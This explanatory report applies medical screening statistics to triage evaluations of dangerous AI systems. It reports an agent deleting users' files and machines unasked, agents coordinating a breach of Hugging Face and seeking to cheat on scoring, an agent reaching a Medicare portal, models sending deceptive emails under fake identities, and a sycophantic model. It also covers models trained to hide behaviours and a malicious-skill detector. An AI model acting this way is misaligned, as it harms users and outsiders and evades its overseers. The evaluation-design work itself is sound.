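A miss can also leave a model without the safeguards it needs. OpenAI treats all three models in its GPT-5.6 family as High in both cybersecurity and biology, and it bases the strength of their safeguards on this rating. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Sol, the most capable of the three, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those on earlier models. If the tests had wrongly put Sol below High, OpenAI would probably have released it with weaker protection. Weaker protection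 makes misuse more likely, so an evaluator who has already estimated the loss from misuse shouldn't count that loss again here.

Finally, the developer has to withdraw the system, if it can. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to fully withdraw a faulty update to GPT-4o in 2025, and that is close to the best case, because the model ran on servers OpenAI controlled. A developer can't recall a model's weights once it has released them.

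A missed case of gestational diabetes harms one woman and her baby, often only slightly. The 60 women whom DIPSI missed in Tamil Nadu differed in their glucose levels and their chances of a later diagnosis. A missed AI system exposes all its users to the same fault. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week when OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

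The worst possible loss is also much harder to estimate for AI systems than for pregnancies, where researchers can count complications in thousands of cases. An AI system that helped someone start an epidemic could cause a loss with no obvious upper limit, and there are no past cases from which to calculate an average.

### Which known failures were false negatives?

Of the best-documented failures, only the GPT-4o update is clearly a false negative. The others happened during testing, or after testing had revealed the problem.

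OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. It made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please, so that it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and released the update, and the problem was obvious two days later.

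The user trial was probably a poor way to detect this fault. OpenAI had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and it believes they helped make the model sycophantic, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Its user trials rely partly on the same kind of rating, so a fault that users like can get through both training and testing.

GPT-5.6 caused a different kind of failure in July 2026. Several developers reported that it had deleted their files and databases without permission, according to OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor. OpenAI had warned in its system card, dated 9 July, that Sol exceeded users' instructions more often than the previous model and occasionally deleted important data. In one internal case, a user asked Sol to delete three virtual machines.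 When it couldn't find them, it ran the clean-up on three others and may have destroyed unsaved work. OpenAI considered such behaviour rare enough to release the model, and advised people to supervise it on long coding tasks. A more sensitive first test would not have prevented the developers' losses, because OpenAI's testing had already found the risk.

The Hugging Face break-in happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult hacking tasks. The model mainly responsible was a research model OpenAI did not intend to release, so no release test had cleared it. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to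 be isolated from one another communicated through a shared software store, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes earlier warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand the significance of this, and the evaluations resumed after repairs. OpenAI also had not applied its chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, to these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These were failures to monitor an evaluation, and a triage test would not have corrected them.

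The incident raises a question about Sol's release tests, in which Sol could not complete an attack on a well-defended target by itself. Within days of the system card's publication, Sol agents at OpenAI had reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, and a test of a single agent would not measure that ability. The incident doesn't show that the test result was wrong, because the research model led the attack and Sol was running with reduced safeguards.

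OpenAI's models also gained access to Australian government websites in June 2026. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported that an agent reached non-public files on a health statistics portal. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the incident happened during internal training and evaluation, so this was not a false negative in release testing either.

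Outside evaluators have had similar problems. In July 2026, Britain's AISI recorded 19 actions by AI models that tried to compromise real people and organisations during its cyber tests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the models created fake identities on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and sent deceptive emails. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol the other two. The Next Web reports that there were 122 test runs. AISI traced all 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, so these figures don't mean that one run in six went wrong.

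| Case | When the harm happened | What earlier testing had found | False negative in release testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | After release | Good scores, but some experts had doubts | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 deleting data, July 2026 | After release | The risk, which OpenAI considered rare | No |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | During training and evaluation | – | No, OpenAI was still training or testing the models |
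| Hugging Face, July 2026 | During an evaluation | Early warnings that OpenAI did not act on | No, the main model was for internal use |
| AISI cyber tests, July 2026 | During an evaluation | For Sol, a tendency to exceed instructions | No, the tests themselves exposed the behaviour |

One clear false negative doesn't mean misses are rare. If a model has a dangerous ability that nobody has used yet, there is no incident to report. Developers may also be slow to notice incidents that do happen. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI did not discover or disclose two incidents it rated critical until months afterwards. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said that AI developers have no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour.

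### The rule for skipping the full test

Suppose that a system has passed the cheap test. Let *q* be the probability that it is dangerous anyway, *L* the loss from missing a dangerous system, and *C* the cost of the full test. Skipping the full test costs *q* × *L* on average. Running it costs *C*, and if the full test is always right and finding the danger prevents the whole loss, there is nothing more to pay. Skipping is therefore justified only if:

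*q* × *L* < *C*

The largest loss at which skipping makes sense is *C* / *q*. The probability *q* is one minus the negative predictive value.

The AI procedures described above have no published sensitivity, so this example borrows figures from DIPSI. With the cut-off lowered to 100 mg/dL, Mohan and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 85.5% and a specificity of 47.7%. Suppose that the full test costs $200,000, roughly the price of a large set of repeated agent tests. At a base rate of 8%, as in Tamil Nadu:

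*q* = (0.145 × 0.08) / (0.145 × 0.08 + 0.477 × 0.92) = 2.6%

$200,000 / 0.026 ≈ $7.8 million (using the unrounded value of *q*)

Skipping the full test pays only if a miss would cost less than about $7.8 million. If a miss would cost $1 billion, skipping the test saves $200,000 but adds an expected loss of about $26 million, even with a negative predictive value of 97.4%.

By the same reasoning, flagged systems should get the full test only if the loss is larger than *C* divided by the probability that a flagged system is dangerous. The cheap test is therefore useful only when the loss lies between this limit and the one for unflagged systems.

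| Base rate | Risk after a negative result | Lower limit: below this loss, test nobody | Upper limit: above this loss, test everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 11.5% | $0.5 million | $1.7 million |
| 8% | 2.6% | $1.6 million | $7.8 million |
| 1% | 0.31% | $12 million | $65 million |
| 0.1% | 0.03% | $120 million | $660 million |

*For a full test costing $200,000. The price of the cheap test is ignored.*

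The upper limit is only about four to five times the lower one, so an evaluator would need to know the potential loss fairly precisely to use a cheap test this weak. A test with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity, WHO's 2014 optimum for tuberculosis triage, would widen the range to between about $0.7 million and $37 million at a base rate of 8%.

### If the assumptions are wrong

The full test may miss some dangerous systems, and finding a danger may not prevent all of the harm. If the full test detects a share *d* of the dangerous systems that passed the cheap test, and detection prevents a share *e* of the loss, the upper limit becomes:

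*C* / (*q* × *d* × *e*)

With *d* at 70% and *e* at 50%, the limit in the example rises from $7.8 million to about $22 million. Skipping the full test is easier to justify here because the test achieves less, though the system is just as dangerous. The deleted files show that *e* can be low in practice, since OpenAI had found the problem and released GPT-5.6 anyway.

To apply the rule, the evaluator also needs the average loss, which may be very different from the typical loss. Suppose that 99% of misses cost $1 million each and 1% cost $10 billion. A typical miss is well below the $7.8 million limit, but the average is about $101 million, so the evaluator should run the full test. If nobody can put a credible upper bound on the worst loss, the average has no definite value, and the rule can't justify skipping the full test.

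### Weak systems and frontier models

Triage works best for a large pool of systems, few of which are likely to be dangerous. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 systems, one of them dangerous, and missing it would cost $300 million. Fully testing them all would cost $200 million, while testing none would lose $300 million. With the same cheap test as before, triage would send about 523 systems to the full test, at a cost of $104.7 million, and leave an expected loss of $43.5 million. Its total of about $148 million is the lowest of the three.

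This calculation is less reliable if many of the systems come from the same original model, because the first-stage test could miss all of them.

Skipping the full test is much harder to justify for a frontier model. If the model had a 30% chance of being dangerous and a miss would again cost $300 million, skipping the full test after a negative result would save $200,000 but add an expected loss of about $35 million. The cheap test would need a sensitivity above 99.9% to justify skipping the full one.

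The base rate could be even higher. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High partly as a precaution, but the decision suggests that models at this level often have dangerous abilities. If the base rate were 90%, a system that passed the first-stage test would still have a 73% chance of being dangerous.

The number of users matters too. At a base rate of 8%, a system with 500 million users reaches the $7.8 million limit if a miss costs each user an average of 1.6 cents. With 10,000 users, the average would have to be about $780. A small user base doesn't limit the harm from misuse, though, because one user may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

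### The costs of testing and of false alarms

The fee may be a small part of what a full test costs. If the test delays a release by three weeks, and each day of delay costs the developer $100,000, the delay adds $2.1 million to the $200,000 fee. This raises the upper limit in the main example from $7.8 million to about $89 million. The developer pays for the delay, but much of the loss from a miss may fall on other people, so developers will tend to skip the full test too often if they make the decision themselves.

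Delaying a release can also harm the public. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing security flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, and that releasing it gives defenders time to prepare before attackers have stronger tools. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument, but if the argument is right, holding back a safe model leaves some computer systems exposed for longer.

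A false alarm can also lead to needless restrictions. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5.6's safeguards cause friction for harmless users, and lets them retry a blocked request with a less capable model. If developers restricted every flagged system without a full test, as clinics treat women after a positive DIPSI result, about seven in eight of the restricted systems in the example would be harmless and needlessly restricted at a base rate of 8%.

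Safeguards also cost money. OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor searching for prompts that could defeat GPT-5.6's protections. At an assumed price of $1 an hour, that is $700,000. If each flagged system needed the same work, a full test that cleared the harmless ones would save an average of about $610,000 per flagged system, three times the price of the test.

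Evaluators' time is limited as well. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack and couldn't evaluate other systems during that time. METR estimates that they used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. In the main example, a flagged system has a 12.4% chance of being dangerous, compared with 2.6% for a cleared one. Evaluators who can't test everything should therefore test the flagged systems first, unless missing a dangerous system among the cleared ones would do about five times as much harm, which could easily be true of a frontier model.

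The full test can also cause damage. If a cyber evaluation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $100 million incident, that adds $100,000 to its expected cost. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI locked away the research model's weights and delayed its training of frontier models. In late August, its largest planned frontier training run was still on hold, partly because of concerns about Astra's abilities.

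Giving a model the same protections during the test that customers get can make the test safer. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal scaffold and instructions could make its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. But a test with those protections may not show what a model can do without them. Stronger isolation and constant monitoring reduce the danger without this limitation. Skipping the test would avoid an accident during it, but a model that attacks outsiders while being tested may also do so in ordinary use.

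## How would a triage evaluation for AI be built and checked?

An evaluator would build a triage evaluation by trying a cheap test on systems that have already had the full evaluation, then check it by giving the full evaluation to some of the systems that pass. The main obstacle is a shortage of dangerous systems to try it on. Showing that a test catches at least 95% of dangerous systems takes at least 59 known examples, and probably no evaluator has that many.

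### Define the danger and the full evaluation

The evaluator first has to specify the dangerous capability or behaviour and choose the full evaluation that decides whether a system has it. Otherwise nobody can tell which systems the triage evaluation missed. The DIPSI studies had this problem because the same woman could have gestational diabetes under one set of criteria but not under another.

Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, work through an example from hacking. The danger is that someone uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three tests:

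- HonestCyberEval shows the model the sections of code that contain planted flaws, and is cheap to set up and run.
- BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which security experts work, but takes much more effort to set up.
- CyberGym covers the most flaws and is highly realistic, but appears to be the most expensive.

HonestCyberEval has been described as a screening evaluation. A model that can't exploit a flaw even with the help this test provides is unlikely to find and exploit one unaided. Success is only weak evidence of danger, and a regulator could respond to it by requiring one of the other tests.

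Making the first test easier than the real task is a reasonable way to raise its sensitivity. However, Mougan and colleagues don't report how many models fail HonestCyberEval but succeed on CyberGym. This could happen if a model refuses to answer or has a poor scaffold.

### How many dangerous systems does the trial need?

Next, the evaluator runs the cheap test on systems that have already had the full evaluation, and the people scoring it shouldn't know which systems are dangerous. Harmless systems are probably easy to find, so specificity is fairly easy to estimate. Sensitivity is harder to estimate because it depends only on the dangerous systems.

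As with rare failures, the sample size depends on the chance of a clean result, which is *R*^*n* for *n* dangerous systems and a test with sensitivity *R*. To claim a sensitivity of at least *R* with confidence *C*, the evaluator needs:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

Quality Digest gives the same formula for deciding how many samples of a product to inspect. The next table also shows how many dangerous systems the trial needs if the test misses one or two of them.

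| Sensitivity to be shown | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

*Known dangerous systems needed for 95% confidence.*

With ten dangerous systems and no misses, the evaluator could claim only that sensitivity is at least 74%.

Medical researchers get these numbers by recruiting widely. *REducing Colonoscopies in patients without significant bowEl DiseasE* is the plan for a British study of stool and urine tests that could spare people a colonoscopy. The researchers want 200 people with significant bowel disease and expect 19% of participants to have it, so they need 1,053 people. Only about 55% return usable samples, so they plan to recruit 1,915.

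The same approach would be far too expensive for AI. If 5% of systems were dangerous, finding 59 of them would take about 1,180 full evaluations. At $50,000 each, that is $59 million.

The trial must also be much larger if the test is allowed few errors. For a prenatal test for sickle cell disease, *Minimally acceptable criteria and required sample size for an accuracy study* calculates that showing a sensitivity above 99% would take 268 affected pregnancies if the test never misses one, and 2,582 if its true sensitivity is 99.5%.

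### Substitutes for dangerous systems

One substitute is an older frontier model that its developer has already rated as dangerous. These models are real products, and some have had extensive full evaluations. But there are few of them, and some, such as ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 in biology, were given that rating as a precaution. Models from the same family may also pass or fail together, so testing five of them may provide little more evidence than testing one.

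Researchers can also train models to have a particular fault. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country's interests. They trained each model on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then used one of two methods to teach it not to confess.

An AI investigator then tried to identify each behaviour, with ten guesses per attempt. With its best tool, it succeeded 58.0% of the time overall, but 86.6% of the time on models trained on documents, using the weaker method to prevent confessions. A trial that used only those models would make the investigator look much better than it is.

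The 56 models are also less varied than they may seem, because they cover only 14 behaviours, each appearing in four versions of the same original model. If a cheap test caught all 56, the evaluator could claim a sensitivity of almost 95% if the results were independent, but only 81% if the four versions were always caught or missed together, since there would then be only 14 separate cases.

Some of the trained models may not have the fault. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) checked 13 smaller AuditBench models before using them. They required each model to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did, and only seven qualified. If the other six didn't have their behaviours at all, a perfect test would flag seven of the 13 and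 have a measured sensitivity of 54%.

Harmless versions of the same models also help to check a screen. Kane and colleagues trained five models to misbehave only when told that nobody would review their answers, and five controls that should never misbehave. Ten standard attacks, such as writing the start of the model's answer for it, produced the bad behaviour equally often in both groups. Those attacks would therefore be useless as a screen, however often they produced a positive result.

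Briefly training a small part of each model on examples of the behaviour did separate the two groups. Models that already had the behaviour learned to show it more readily. The method also worked on all seven AuditBench models that qualified, and on two publicly available models with faults that nobody had deliberately trained into them. Naturally occurring faults like these are probably the most realistic substitutes, but evaluators have to find them first.

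Substitutes for dangerous abilities are harder to make than substitutes for bad behaviour. OpenAI judged even its retrained gpt-oss to be below the High threshold, and a model that reached the threshold would be dangerous to keep. An evaluator will probably have to use both older models and specially trained ones, and should report the results for each group separately.

### Fix the required sensitivity, then set the cut-off

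Before looking at the scores, the evaluator should choose the required sensitivity based on how much harm a miss would do. Otherwise the evaluator may be tempted to choose a cut-off that gives a manageable number of referrals and accept whatever sensitivity results. WHO worked in this order when it set its tuberculosis standards.

Suppose the evaluator requires 95% sensitivity and has 59 known dangerous systems. The simplest cut-off is the lowest score among them. The test then catches all 59 by design, so that result means little by itself. But if future dangerous systems resemble these 59, the evaluator can be 95% confident that at least 95% of them will score at or above the cut-off. With only ten known systems, an average of one in 11 future dangerous systems would score below the cut-off. Setting the cut-off somewhat below the lowest score gives some protection if future systems differ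 from the known ones.

This reasoning holds only if the evaluator settled the questions and scoring before testing the 59 systems. If they kept changing the test until all 59 scored well, they need to check it on new systems.

### Refer a system after any positive result

If no single cheap test is sensitive enough, the evaluator can use several and refer any system that is positive on at least one, as in METR's template. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) describes a prostate cancer study in which 403 men had an MRI scan, an ultrasound scan and a blood test. The 182 men (45%) with at least one positive result were offered a biopsy.

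The required sensitivity applies to the whole set of tests, so the evaluator should try them together on the known systems. A second test adds most if it misses systems for different reasons than the first. For instance, a short agent task with its own scaffold might catch a model that does badly on written questions.

### Test some of the systems that pass

Once the triage evaluation is in use, the evaluator needs to find out what it misses. If only the systems that screen positive get the full test, the measured sensitivity will be 100% whatever the true figure, an extreme case of verification bias that can also occur with the glucose challenge.

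Cronin and Vickers give a less extreme example, with invented figures, in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (2008). A scan looks abnormal in 100 of 500 patients and normal in the other 400.

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Had cancer, of those biopsied | Estimated cancers among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
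| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But doctors biopsied 75% of the patients with abnormal scans and only 10% of the others, so they found few of the cancers the scan missed. The correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, cancer is equally common in those who had a biopsy and those who didn't. With this correction, the scan found about 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of 57%. Its specificity rises from 58% to 91%.

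The correction works only if the patients with normal scans who have a biopsy are typical of those who don't. The evaluator should therefore choose cleared systems at random for the full evaluation. In the prostate study, 221 men were negative on all three tests, and only one of them had a biopsy, because separate software had flagged his scan. One biopsy, on a man chosen for that reason, can't show how many cancers the tests missed. Day and colleagues recommend giving the full test to a random share of those who test negative.

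Even a random sample gives a poor estimate of sensitivity if it contains few misses. In the example from Cronin and Vickers, the estimated sensitivity would be 77% if two cancers were found among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans, 87% if one were found, and 100% if none were.

A study of a blood test for prostate cancer shows how misleading a count of zero missed cases can be. Its figures implied that no cancers had been found in men under 60 with very low readings. Cronin and Vickers estimate that there may have been well over 100, based on a trial that biopsied men regardless of their readings.

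Evaluators may also be tempted to save effort by checking cleared systems less thoroughly, for example by waiting for reports of harm. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a weaker reference standard for negative results exaggerates both sensitivity and specificity. For example, a model with a dangerous ability that nobody had used yet would count as correctly cleared.

### An example with 200 models

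Suppose that an evaluator has 200 models to assess, of which 10 are dangerous. A total of 200 is plausible, because the experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers, cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the AI Act's compute threshold within a few years. The cheap test costs $500, with 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity. The full test costs $50,000 and is always right.

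| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 76 | 85 |
| Cleared | 1 | 114 | 115 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The cheap tests cost $100,000 and the 85 full tests cost $4.25 million, for a total of $4.35 million. Giving all 200 models the full test would cost $10 million. Triage therefore saves $5.65 million but misses one dangerous model, so it is worthwhile only if the miss would cost less than the amount saved.

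The evaluator doesn't know that there is one miss, so they audit some of the 115 cleared models by giving them the full test.

| Share of cleared models audited | Models audited | Chance of finding the miss | Total cost, including triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 10% | $4.95 million |
| 25% | 29 | 25% | $5.80 million |
| 50% | 58 | 50% | $7.25 million |
| 95% | 110 | 96% | $9.85 million |

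A 10% audit would fail to find the miss about nine times in ten. Finding it with 95% confidence would take almost as much testing as giving every model the full test.

The small audit also measures sensitivity poorly. The true sensitivity is 90%, but if the audit doesn't catch the missed dangerous model, the corrected estimate is 100%. If it does, the evaluator would infer that one in 12 cleared models is dangerous, or about 9.6 of the 115, and estimate the sensitivity at 48%.

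An audit that finds no missed dangerous models can't rule out a very bad test. If the cheap test had missed 24 dangerous models instead of one, its sensitivity would be only 27%, about the same as DIPSI's in Tamil Nadu. An audit of 12 models would still find none of the 24 about 5% of the time.

Evaluators who use the same test could find misses sooner by combining their audit results. If the test screened ten similar groups of models, 10% audits would have a 67% chance of finding at least one miss. Raising this to 95% would take 28 groups. Evaluators could also audit more of the models just below the cut-off, as long as they gave those results less weight to compensate. They should still audit some models with very low scores, because a dangerous model that refuses every question might score zero.

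To catch more dangerous models, the evaluator would do better to add another cheap test. Suppose a second $500 test is equally accurate, its errors are independent, and a positive on either test leads to the full test. The two tests would catch 99% of dangerous models and send about 132 models to the full test, at a total cost of about $6.8 million. Each extra dangerous model caught would cost about $2.7 million, compared with $5.75 million for the audit. But if both tests missed the same models, the second would catch nothing extra, and only an audit could reveal the problem.

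### When a result expires

A negative result needs an expiry date and a list of events that would make it expire sooner. The code published by the European Commission uses both. Developers run "lighter-touch" evaluations at set points, defined by measures such as time, training compute or the number of people with access. They test more thoroughly if these results or incident reports give them reason to.

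The developer must also reassess a model if any of these things undermines its case that the risks are acceptable:

- The model gets more training, new tools or more computing power at run time.
- People start using it in a substantially different way.
- It, or a similar model, causes or nearly causes a serious incident.
- Better evaluation methods appear, or new evidence shows that the old tests were unreliable.

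If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the reassessment before releasing the new version. For its most capable models, it must also update its report to regulators every six months, with some exceptions.

Under this code, a model needs the full assessment before release even if it scores well on a light test. At other times, the light tests only help the developer decide when to do more assessment. The code covers only models that may pose systemic risk, so a triage evaluation that lets some systems skip the full test would have to be for less capable ones.

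Under METR's template, developers also forecast how much training compute would take their models past the limits on the first-stage tests. This gives them time to arrange the full evaluation.

The triage test also needs an expiry date. A cut-off that worked on last year's models may fail on models trained in a new way, so the evaluator should recheck it on recent dangerous systems.

### Positives that nobody can afford to confirm

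The evaluator should decide in advance what happens to flagged models if the money runs out. Suppose they can afford only 40 of the 85 full tests in the example and choose which models to test at random. They would find about four of the nine dangerous models the cheap test had flagged. If they treated the other 45 models as cleared, the share of dangerous models found would fall from 90% to 42%.

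Testing the models with the highest scores first would probably find more of the dangerous ones. A mid-priced test, such as BountyBench in the hacking example, could also clear some of the others. Any models still in doubt should get safeguards or a delayed release, as if they were dangerous. As with DIPSI, acting without confirmation has a drawback, because restricting all 45 models would mean restricting about 40 harmless ones.

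METR's template treats an unresolved result as positive. It also gives a developer four weeks from the start of the full evaluation to confirm that its security matches the model's abilities. A developer that misses this deadline must stop further frontier development until it has that confirmation.

### A working system: SkillSieve

Hou and Yang (2026), in *SkillSieve*, built a cheap-first system that looks for malicious "skills", which are add-ons for AI agents. A skill contains written instructions and sometimes code, and it can use the agent's access to files and passwords. SkillSieve checks each one in up to three stages:

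1. A program looks for suspicious patterns in the text, code and description, and gives the skill a score from 0 to 1. Skills below 0.3 pass.
2. A language model makes four separate checks on the rest, such as whether the instructions match the skill's stated purpose.
3. Three other language models vote on the skills that still look suspicious. If they disagree, they read each other's evidence and vote again. If two then vote "safe" and one "malicious", the system blocks the skill until a person reviews it.

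Hou and Yang tested it on 390 skills that people had checked, 55 of them malicious.

| After stage | Malicious skills still flagged | Harmless skills still flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 of 55 | 106 of 335 (31.6%) |
| 2 | 55 of 55 | 28 of 335 (8.4%) |
| 3 | 52 of 55 | 5 of 335 (1.5%) |

*Skills awaiting human review count as flagged.*

All three misses were malicious skills that every model in the final stage labeled safe. That stage also removed 23 false alarms. An operator more worried about misses could have people review all 83 skills left after the second stage.

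Hou and Yang chose the cut-off of 0.3 using these same skills, after seeing that the lowest malicious score was 0.35. Even if the 55 malicious skills were typical of future ones, catching all of them would show only that the first stage's sensitivity is at least 94.7%. They may not be typical, because many skills in the test set share authors. A machine-learning alternative to the first stage had an F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, of 0.918, but only 0.671 on skills by authors who weren't in its training data.

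High sensitivity is also easy to achieve if false alarms don't matter. Another scanner, SkillScan, caught all 55 malicious skills too, but it flagged 91.6% of the harmless ones, so it would have saved very little as a first stage.

SkillSieve's first stage scanned a public archive of 49,592 skills in 31 minutes on a $440 computer and flagged 6,871 of them (13.9%). The later stages cost about $0.04 per flagged skill, or about $0.006 per skill across the whole archive. Running the later stages on every skill would have cost about $2,000 instead of $300, and a single stolen password could cost more than the $1,700 saved.

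Hou and Yang don't report an audit of the 42,721 skills that the first stage cleared. Running the later stages on a random sample of 300 would cost about $12. If those stages were accurate and flagged none of them, the evaluator could be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the cleared skills were malicious, which could still be more than 400 skills.
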